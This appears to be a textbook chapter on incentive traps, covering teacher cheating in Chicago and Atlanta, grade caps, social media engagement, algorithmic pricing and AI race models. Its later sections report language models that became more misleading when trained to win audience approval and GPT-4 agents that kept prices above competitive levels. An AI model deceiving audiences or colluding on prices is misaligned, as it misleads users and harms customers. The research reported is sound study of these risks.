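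### What happened when test scores began to count

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics, mainly to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. Then the school system's new chief executive, Paul Vallas, began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the test's national norm in reading. If a school didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign all the staff. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. In 2002 the No Child Left Behind Act extended this approach to the whole country by requiring states to test children every year and intervene in schools that repeatedly missed their targets.

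A cut-off like Chicago's gives teachers a reason to focus on pupils just below the national norm. Suppose a school has 200 pupils and 29 of them reach the norm. One more would make 30, or exactly 15 per cent, and save the school from probation. A pupil far below the norm could make two years' progress in one without raising that percentage.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) studied cheating by teachers and administrators, the crudest way to raise a score. Using every answer that Chicago pupils gave on the test from 1993 to 2000, they looked for classes that were odd in two ways at once.

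One clue was a jump in scores that didn't last, since children who have learned nothing extra will fall back the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against all the others, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class with a rank of 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. If a gifted teacher had produced the same jump and the children then made an ordinary gain, the class would get only 1.15. A class that was average in both years gets 0.5.

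The other clue was in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry tends to fill in answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Pupils may also seem to get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Strange answer patterns and short-lived jumps in scores can each occur by chance. In classes with ordinary answer patterns, the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the strangest answers, short-lived jumps were far more common than expected from this weak relationship. Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating, and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

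The true figure is probably higher. In a test that simulated cheating by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, the method detected fewer than 60 per cent of the cheats. It wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of simulated good teachers who had raised scores by the same amount.

In 2002 Chicago retested more than 100 classes to check suspicions of cheating. The retests took place a few weeks after the original exam, under supervision that made cheating impossible. The average Chicago class had gained 14.3 points in reading since the previous spring.

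| Type of class | Reading gain on the original test | Reading gain on the supervised retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheats lost more than half their gains, while the classes that seemed to have good teachers kept theirs.

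Teachers also cheated more when they had more to gain. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones, where the reforms posed little threat. In a class well below average, one reform raised the rate of cheating on any given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with a usual rate of 1.1 per cent. Teachers cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, who were the most likely to reach the threshold with a little help. Cheating was 65 per cent less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of correct answers.

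This is strong evidence for the incentive explanation, because the rewards changed abruptly and behaviour changed where the new rewards applied. The city didn't have to carry out its worst threat, closure, against any elementary school on probation in those years. But the great majority of classes, including most of the weak ones, showed no sign of cheating. The reforms explain why cheating became more common, but not why one teacher cheated and another in the same position didn't.

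### Pressure and guilt in Atlanta

Atlanta's schools won national praise in the 2000s for their rising test scores, but in 2011 state investigators reported that many of the gains were false. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 teachers and principals, 82 of whom confessed (Office of Governor Nathan Deal, *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe*, 2011). The investigators had picked schools with suspicious results, so the proportion is weak evidence about the rest of the district.

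*Report Details 'Culture of Cheating' in Atlanta Schools* (Samuels, 2011) describes how school staff changed pupils' test answers. Pupils normally change one or two wrong answers to right ones on a 40-question test, but some Atlanta classes averaged 15 such changes. Teachers at one school took the answer sheets to a colleague's house for a weekend "changing party". At another, a testing coordinator saw the principal altering answers while wearing gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints.

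The investigators blamed the cheating mainly on pressure to meet targets. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because the teacher's pupils had scored badly. Staff who reported cheating had good reason to expect punishment. The investigators sympathised but said they didn't mean to excuse anyone. Prosecutors indicted 35 people, of whom 21 pleaded guilty and two died before trial, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. A jury convicted 11 of the other 12.

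Some responses to the same pressure are much easier to defend. A teacher who spends more time on reading and less on history is doing what the targets reward, but openly, so parents can object. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt noticed that some teachers seemed to fill in questions that pupils had left blank, which could only help because the test didn't penalize guessing. They left these cases out of their count of cheating, partly because a teacher could claim to have taught the class to guess. But nobody could give a parent an innocent explanation for changing a child's wrong answers to right ones.

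The cheating also harmed the children. Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, estimated that cheats had altered the answers of 7,064 pupils in 2009. These pupils later lost a quarter to a half of a normal year's progress in reading and English, though the results for mathematics were mixed. One likely reason for the loss is that a child with a false pass doesn't get extra help.

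The pressure explains the cheating but doesn't excuse it, and it left some people with less freedom than others. A new teacher whose principal ran the scheme had less freedom than the principal, and the officials who set the targets had the most. Those officials had clear warnings of cheating by early 2006 and ignored them. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, denied any intentional wrongdoing and died before her trial. Michael Pitts, one of the convicted regional directors, later apologised in court and said he "should have known cheating was occurring", according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*.

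### Did the pressure also improve learning?

Test-based pressure did some children lasting good. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools in the 1990s into adulthood. To avoid a "Low-Performing" rating, a school needed at least 25 per cent of its pupils to pass the state's exams in 1995, rising to 50 per cent in 2000. A school could therefore be safe one year and in danger the next, which let the researchers compare its year groups.

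Pupils whose school was in danger did better in mathematics and were more likely to complete a four-year degree. At 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. At least part of the improvement was real, because teachers who can fake test scores cannot fake their pupils' wages about ten years later. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had started with low scores.

Schools close to earning a higher rating, "Recognized", were also under pressure, but their pupils gained nothing overall and their weakest pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings. Deming and colleagues found strong signs that these schools had classified weak pupils as needing special education, which removed their scores from the school's results. Whether the pressure harmed pupils therefore depended on the easiest way to reach the target. Schools at the bottom seem to have taught their weak pupils more, while schools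 nearer the top seem to have found it easier to exclude those pupils' scores.

The national evidence is less clear. By 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, had concluded that test-based incentives had so far done little or nothing for learning. The government began to relax the No Child Left Behind rules that year, and scores began to falter in 2013. In Schwartz's *The U.S. Is in a 'Learning Recession.' Is NCLB's End to Blame?* (2026), Thomas Kane of Harvard compares relaxing the rules to "turning off the smoke alarm", but admits that it is hard to tell whether this caused the decline. Social media and absence from school may also have contributed. Scores fell about as much in states that kept the old rules as in states with waivers, according to K-12 Dive, but accountability was breaking down in both groups. The Texas study is better evidence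 because it compares pupils at the same school under different amounts of pressure.

### The race for college places

Every child in a class can learn to read, but a sought-after university has a limited number of places, so parents who want one for their child have to outdo other parents.

*The Rug Rat Race* (Ramey and Ramey, 2010) used 13 surveys of how Americans spent their time between 1965 and 2008. After the early 1990s, mothers with a college degree increased their childcare by more than nine hours a week, and less educated mothers by more than four. One survey from the early 1990s probably undercounted childcare, which would exaggerate the rise. But measured from 1975, the increases are still about eight and four hours, after adjusting for the number and ages of the children. Fathers' childcare also increased, but by less. At market wages, the parents' extra time was worth over $300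 billion a year.

This was puzzling because graduates' wages were rising, so each hour away from work cost them more. Ramey and Ramey attribute it to the number of young people heading for college, which grew quickly from the mid-1990s while places at good colleges became scarcer. In their model, when good places are plentiful, the last few go to the children of less educated parents, and nobody has to do much to get in. When places are scarce, graduate parents compete for the last few and raise the amount of preparation everyone needs.

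Suppose 120 children apply for 100 places, and each child's parents spend five hours a week preparing them. If every family raises this to ten hours, the parents together give up another 600 hours a week, and 20 children still miss out. If only one family went back to five hours, its child would probably be one of the 20.

A comparison with Canada supports this account. Canadian universities differ less in prestige, and educated Canadian parents barely changed the time they spent on childcare. Within the United States, parents spent more time in states where competition for college was stiffer. Ramey and Ramey also point out that Black and Hispanic parents spent less time than white parents, perhaps because affirmative action reduced the competition they faced. This last comparison is weaker, since income and working hours could also explain the gap. The Canadian comparison also doesn't rule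 out the possibility that American ideas about good parenting changed for reasons that had little to do with college.

South Korean families compete mainly by paying for lessons. In 2024 about 80 per cent of schoolchildren there had private tutoring, which cost about 29 trillion won in total, or roughly $21 billion. The government banned most private tutoring in 1980, but the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Seoul later ordered tutoring academies to close by 10 p.m., but families still compete within those hours.

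China went further in July 2021, when it stopped companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects and banned such classes at weekends and in the holidays. Most of the licensed centres soon closed. But the entrance exams for senior high schools and universities still ranked children for scarce places, and parents had as much reason to compete as before. Many turned to illegal private tutors, who often charged more than the old classes had, so richer families kept an advantage that others could no longer afford.

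We can distinguish effort that builds skill from effort that only improves a child's rank by asking whether it would still be worth making if every other family did the same. Reading to a child would be, and so would teaching a teenager to do algebra. Practising the examiners' favourite tricks mostly changes who comes first. So does taking up another hobby to impress an admissions officer, unless the child enjoys it. Time diaries can't show how much of parents' time went to each kind of effort, because they record hours and not what children learned. But an important part of the American increase went on organising older children's activities and driving them there, which teaches them very little. Canadian teenagers have also continued to outscore Americans in international mathematics tests, although Canadian parents made no similar increase. Schools in the two countries differ in many ways,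 so this is only a hint that much of the American effort was wasted.

### Why a strict professor loses out

Suppose one professor gives an A to 30 per cent of a class and another gives an A to 60 per cent. Students who want a good record will tend to choose the second. The strict professor gets smaller classes and worse student ratings, which can matter for promotion. Employers can't easily tell from a transcript which professor grades more generously, so the generous professor's students look better than they are. Each easy A also makes every other A slightly less informative, but the professor who gives it is hardly affected.

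Students may also work less. Sass and colleagues cite Babcock, who estimated that students study half as much for a class where the average expected grade is an A as for one where it is a C.

Strict grading can hurt a department, as happened at Wellesley, a women's college in Massachusetts. In 2004 the college limited the average grade in most lower-level courses to a B+. The sciences and economics already graded that strictly, but many humanities and social science departments had to lower their grades. The economists Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana compared the two groups in 2014 and found that the second group lost students and majors, and its professors received worse ratings. Gaps in grades between racial groups also widened in those departments. The professors hadn't suddenly become worse teachers, so generous grades had probably been attracting students and raising their ratings.

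A whole university can lose out in the same way. In 2004 Princeton asked its departments to give A-range grades for no more than 35 per cent of undergraduate coursework, but its main rivals didn't follow. Princeton dropped the numerical targets in 2014, after a committee reported that the targets made students anxious and that people at other universities were using them to recruit against Princeton.

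In October 2025, a report by Amanda Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, found that about 60 per cent of undergraduate grades were A's, up from about a quarter two decades earlier. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the share in philosophy courses rose from 30 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent ten years later. Students may have improved a little in that time, but it is hard to believe that twice as many were outstanding.

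In the debate that followed, one supporter of reform argued that appeals to grade more strictly had only small, temporary and uneven effects. She said that junior staff, women and minorities best understood the disadvantages of acting alone, whereas a cap "binds us all equally" (Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*). In May 2026 professors voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20 per cent of the students plus four. A class of 20 can have eight A's and a class of 80 can have 20 (GBH, 2026). A-minuses remain unlimited. The faculty also voted by 364 to 292 against letting courses opt out (CBS News, *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*, 2026).

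The vote is good evidence that many professors meant what they said about being trapped. When offered a limit that also bound their colleagues, about 70 per cent of those who voted supported it. *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* (Harvard Magazine, 2026) reports that they also agreed to award college honours by students' average percentile rank instead of their average grade. That gives students less reason to look for generous graders.

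But the cap replaces some of the old problem with competition for rank. In a class of 200, only 44 students can get an A, so a student who helps a classmate may lose an A to them. In *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (2026), Yu, a Harvard student, describes fears that future medical students will feed one another wrong answers, but expects cooperation to survive because many assignments are too hard to do alone. The editorial board of The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard doesn't require a common distribution of grades. In an advanced mathematics course that only exceptional students take, more than a fifth may do exceptional work. Some performing arts courses are considering abandoning letter grades, which would also free them from the cap.

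The cap takes effect in autumn 2027, and Harvard will review it after three years. It doesn't bind other universities, so Harvard's graduates, like Princeton's before them, could end up competing for jobs with people whose colleges still give mostly A's. By November 2026 Yale was considering its own cap, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). If Yale adopts it, Harvard will have one fewer rival that can attract applicants by promising easier grades.

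## Why do technology companies make products that many users wish did not exist?

Many students use apps that they would like to see abolished, just as they can dislike grade inflation and still choose the generous professor. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several widely used platforms had never been invented. Yet the typical user spends more than two hours a day on social media. Companies make these products because they earn more the longer people stay.

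### How competition for attention works

Most social media companies charge users nothing and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. Suppose an app has 10 million users who each spend an hour a day on it, and advertisers pay 10 cents for each hour of a user's attention. The app earns $1 million a day. If each user stays six minutes longer, it earns another $100,000 a day at almost no extra cost.

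The app's software has to pick a few dozen posts for each user out of thousands. It predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as pressing "like" or replying. It then multiplies each probability, *p*, by a weight, *w*, that the company has chosen, and shows the posts with the highest totals:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.185. A sneer at the user's home town, with a 1 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of an angry reply, scores 0.68 and ranks above the photo, although no engineer decided to promote sneering. The formula also took points off posts that users were likely to report, so the worst abuse could still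 rank low.

Engagement is a reasonable proxy for what people value, up to a point, since people often watch things because they enjoy them. But they also watch things they don't enjoy, much as drivers slow down to look at a car crash, and the software counts both kinds of watching as success.

A company that shows less compelling material loses some of its users' time to rivals. Suppose the same teenagers spend an hour a day on each of two apps. One app stops playing the next video automatically, and its users now spend 40 minutes there instead of 60. If 15 of those 20 minutes go to the other app, the first company loses a third of its revenue and each teenager gets back only five minutes a day. If both apps make the change and time on each falls to 50 minutes, each company loses a sixth of its revenue, half as much as the first company lost by acting alone, and each teenager gets back 20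 minutes a day, four times as much as before.

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, made the same argument when it accepted limits on teenagers' use: "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is probably true of many teenagers, who already use several apps a day.

However, a few companies hold most of the audience in this market, and the largest are very profitable, unlike a thousand struggling fish farms on a lake. When Meta settled with the American states in August 2026, it expected a legal expense of about $10 billion in a single quarter and otherwise left its financial forecasts unchanged. Meta therefore has plenty of what Mowshowitz calls slack. Competition makes restraint expensive for Meta, but the company can still afford it.

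### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Users may also be trapped. Bursztyn and his colleagues define a *product market trap* as a product that people feel pressure to use because others use it, even though they would prefer it did not exist. They tested whether TikTok and Instagram fit this definition in a study of more than 1,000 American college students, with a maps app for comparison.

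The researchers first asked how much money each student would want in return for deactivating an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. They told students that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to someone who had asked for that much or less. Under this rule, students did best by answering truthfully. Suppose four weeks of Instagram are worth $50 to a student. If she asks for $70 and the draw is $60, she misses an offer she would have accepted. If she asks for $30 and the draw is $40, she gives up the app for less than it is worth to her.

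The second question was the same, except that the researchers would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate. In the third, every participant at the university, including the student, would deactivate together. Students could ask for money to accept this or offer money to make it happen.

| Average amount for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
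| Payment a user wants for leaving when others may leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

Economists usually measure a product's benefit to people as what they would pay for it, or what they would want for giving it up, minus its price. By that measure, TikTok, which is free, is worth $55 to its average user. But *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal article on the experiment, points out that this measure holds everyone else's behaviour fixed.

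Suppose a student's well-being over the four weeks is worth $100 if nobody on campus uses TikTok, $76 if everyone including her uses it, and $21 if everyone but her uses it. She would want $55 to quit by herself, the difference between $76 and $21, but she would pay $24 for everyone to quit, the difference between $100 and $76. The usual measure counts the whole $55 as a benefit from TikTok, although it is mostly the value to her of avoiding a harm created by other people's use of TikTok. This harm, an externality, falls hardest on people who stay away. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid something for a campus-wide deactivation.

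Persuading a few friends to leave would not solve the problem. Even when students expected some classmates to deactivate their accounts, the average TikTok user wanted $39 to join them. That makes the trap look more like the fish farmers' problem than like an assurance game, in which people will act once they are confident that the others will. But the students knew that only some of their classmates would deactivate, so the result doesn't show what they would do if almost nobody on campus used TikTok.

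The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users, and $6 for four weeks is not much. But when asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. Some TikTok users may have wanted a month's break for the whole campus without wanting to abolish the app. Only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without the maps app, so they weren't simply complaining about technology.

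All the participants were college students aged 18 or over, who live close together and may worry more than most people about missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that children and older adults may differ. The experiment measured preferences rather than health, so it can't show whether the apps make anyone ill.

Users and companies are trapped in different ways. Students keep using an app because other students use it, and the company that owns the app profits from this. The company can also make the app harder to leave, for instance by sending notifications about what friends are doing. Among students who wanted an app gone but kept using it, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

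### What did the companies know?

Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that Meta's rivals largely use the same mixture of video formats, recommendation software and notifications. Similar conduct by companies with different owners and leaders is one sign that incentives are influencing them. But incentives may explain why companies adopted these designs and not why they kept them after learning of possible harm.

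Some of Meta's own staff had warned of harm years earlier. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in which some teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Meta replied that the finding applied to girls who already had such worries, and that for most other problems, more teenagers said the app helped than said it made things worse. The surveys couldn't establish what caused the girls' unhappiness, but they gave managers a reason to investigate. Massachusetts later alleged in a lawsuit that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had personally overruled senior colleagues who wanted to ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the lawsuit, he said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. If that account is right, he was responsible for the decision to allow them.

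In 2026 American courts began to rule on such claims. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged the mental health of children and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties.

In August a judge in the same case held that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public's health, safety or comfort. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that he found Meta had intentionally used features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* reports that he also compared the platforms to factories. The comparison fits the idea of an externality, because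 a factory owner is in business to sell goods and the smoke is a by-product.

The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to fund treatment for young people, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. But he refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation software (PPC Land, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

In March, a Los Angeles jury also found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had sued over harm from the companies' designs. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed.

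The trial was meant to be the first of several test cases that would help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims were worth. Most of the later cases have settled instead, as Bansal (2026) explains in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* In late October and early November, Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers whose trial was about to begin, weeks after TikTok and YouTube did. A company that settles admits nothing and sets no precedent. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defences, because it is hard to prove that a particular feature harmed a particular person. He believes they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of an enormous verdict.

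These findings don't suggest that anyone at Meta wanted teenagers to suffer. The New Mexico jury described conduct closer to that of banks that sold loans they knew had failed inspection. That counts as malice, even if the people responsible would have preferred to make the money some other way. The appeals could change the legal outcome, and a verdict against a company doesn't establish how much each manager knew. Still, the jury's finding of concealment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harm had no villain.

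### Meta asks its rivals to join in

Meta's settlement with the states allows a further test, because Meta now says that it supports a limit that would bind its rivals too.

The states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this, but settled on 26 August, eight days into a trial in California. According to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026), the terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta will also hide the number of likes from users under 18 and ban the cosmetic surgery filters.

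If competing platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta will also pay the states roughly $5 billion on top of the approximately $12 billion it owes regardless. The stricter limits therefore work like a fish farmers' pact that takes effect only when the others sign, except that Meta has to apply weaker limits in the meantime.

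This suggests that Meta really does fear losing users to its rivals. But the rivals would also have to make large payments, so Meta may just want their costs to rise along with its own. It may also expect them to refuse, in which case it keeps the $5 billion and the milder limits. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials a "bounty" to impose specific rules on its competitors. TikTok soon made a similar deal with Alabama. It will pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

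The timing also counts against Meta. Kelly Stonelake worked there for 15 years before becoming a whistleblower. In Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), she agrees that the industry needs a common standard but asks why it took a courtroom to get Meta to say so. She points out that the industry had argued for years that companies should be trusted to develop their own safety measures. The settlement also does not restrict endless scrolling. So Meta's current support for a common rule is believable, but it is weak evidence that the lack of one held Meta back before the lawsuits.

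### Training AI to please an audience

People who design an app can at least notice what it does to its users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether an AI system would become less honest if its developers trained it only to win over an audience. Their title comes from Alexander's essay on Moloch.

The researchers used two small, publicly downloadable language models (AI systems that produce text), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message and chose the one they preferred.

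El and Zou then trained the models to produce more of what the majority had chosen. One method trained the model only on the winning messages. The other, called *text feedback*, also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. The trained and untrained models then competed for the audience's approval on new material. A more capable model, GPT-4o, checked each message against the original description, biography or article and flagged harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

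| Task and model | Trained model's share of wins against the untrained one | Misleading messages before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
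| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, amounts to about three more misleading posts in every hundred. That could still matter a lot on a platform with millions of posts a day. Some of the errors were small. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78, and another advertised a sports watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The models made these errors despite instructions to stay truthful.

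Other kinds of harmful content also increased. Populist rhetoric rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent of Llama's. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common with both models, but stayed below 2 per cent.

Winning and misleading people are less closely linked than the name "Moloch's Bargain" implies. After training, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers. Even after training, Qwen's posts were misleading less often than Llama's were before training, so the choice of model could matter more than the pressure to compete.

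El and Zou's best-known figures also need care, because some of them combine results from different training methods or models. Their summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both results are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, and the method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. The summary also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes, which comes from Llama, with increases in disinformation and populism that come from Qwen. The social media figures do come from the same model and method.

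Real people shared at least some of the simulated shoppers' preferences. El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version to the original in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This supports the claim that the training made sales pitches more persuasive. But the simulated shoppers never received a product, so they couldn't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time, which is how customers keep many real sellers honest.

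The training also involved less competition than the title suggests. Each model learned from choices between its own messages, and no rival was taking its customers. The experiment is therefore best understood as a test of what happens when developers reward a proxy measure, in this case an audience's approval. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the dishonesty comes from the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training itself. Both models are also far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. A stronger model might stick to the facts better under this pressure, or be better at misleading people without being caught by the checker.

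### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Software can also harm customers by reducing competition. Take the two petrol stations from the earlier example, which each made $500 a day as long as both charged high prices. Suppose each owner leaves pricing to a program that tries different prices and repeats whatever earns the most over time. One program cuts its price and makes $700 that day. The other then cuts its price too, and both make $300 a day for three days before prices recover. The first program averages $400 a day over the four days, less than the $500 it would have made by keeping its price high. After enough such episodes, both programs may settle on high prices, though neither owner has asked for this or spoken to the other.

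Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) produced this result in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their programs began with no knowledge of the market and couldn't communicate. The researchers measured the outcome as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. With two sellers, Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell as the number of sellers grew, but was still above a half with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both gradually went back up. This is how a human cartel disciplines its members.

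The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, more than most real shops could run. Language models can skip most of that training because they have already been trained on a good deal of writing about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the models' written plans often referred to avoiding price wars. Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions included a statement that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales.

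Preventing pricing programs from retaliating might not be enough to protect customers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, proves that prices can stay above the competitive level even when neither seller's program punishes the other for a price cut. This happens when one seller uses a standard learning program and the other chooses the prices that earn the most against it.

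There is some evidence of the same thing outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations had a local market to themselves, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices, so they may have misclassified some. But if the software had simply made stations more efficient, margins should also have risen where only one station adopted it, and they didn't.

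American competition law forbids agreements to fix prices but generally doesn't forbid high prices as such, so it is unclear what the owners in these examples would have done wrong. They may not know that their customers are paying too much. An owner whose margins rise after installing the software has a reason to find out why, but also a good financial reason not to.

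## Do models and experiments show that racing makes AI development less safe?

A company that builds dangerous AI could harm its rivals and itself as well as its customers, whereas a petrol station owner whose software keeps prices high harms only the customers. Many researchers worry that an AI system more capable than people could escape its developers' control and cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. Precautions against this take staff, time and computing power that a company could otherwise use to get ahead. If competitors cut those precautions to keep up with one another, they could cause a disaster that none of them wants.

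Researchers can't rerun the AI race under different rules, so most use formal models. They specify what the competitors want and can do, then work out what rational competitors would choose. A model can show that racing is dangerous under certain assumptions, but it can't show that those assumptions hold for real companies.

### Skill, safety and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its *s* is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, this assumes that a disaster would hurt all the teams equally. The model also includes *enmity*,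 or how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. If their enmity is 1, the trailing team will give up all its safety for a chance to win. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its own safety down to about 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If their enmity is 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to the trailing team as its own, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.4. To overtake it, the trailing team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, leaving itself less than a 20 per cent chance of success. It would rather accept a 40 per cent chance that the leader succeeds, which is worth as much to it as a 20 per cent chance of its own success.

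Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that knowing more about the teams' skills increases it too. Suppose two completely hostile teams each have a skill level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. If both teams know both levels, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster is about 67 per cent. If neither team knows even its own skill, each settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance is 50 per cent. With five teams, the figures rise to about 83 and 80 per cent. When teams know the race is close, they cut safety because even a small cut could decide it. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but this happens too rarely to make up the difference.

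Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and never sees what the others chose. Real companies watch one another for years, and later models show that doing so can change the result.

### Two companies and a shared disaster

A simpler example shows when a race is a trap. Two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one or both race, there is a 50% chance of success, which is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other company. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If the attempt fails, both companies lose an amount *D*, even if only one raced.

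| A company's average result | If its rival races | If its rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 25 − *D*/2 | 50 − *D*/2 |
| It holds back | −*D*/2 | 0 |

The size of the disaster determines which game the companies are playing.

| Cost of failure | Both race | One races alone | One holds back while the other races | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 40 | 5 | 30 | −20 | 0 |
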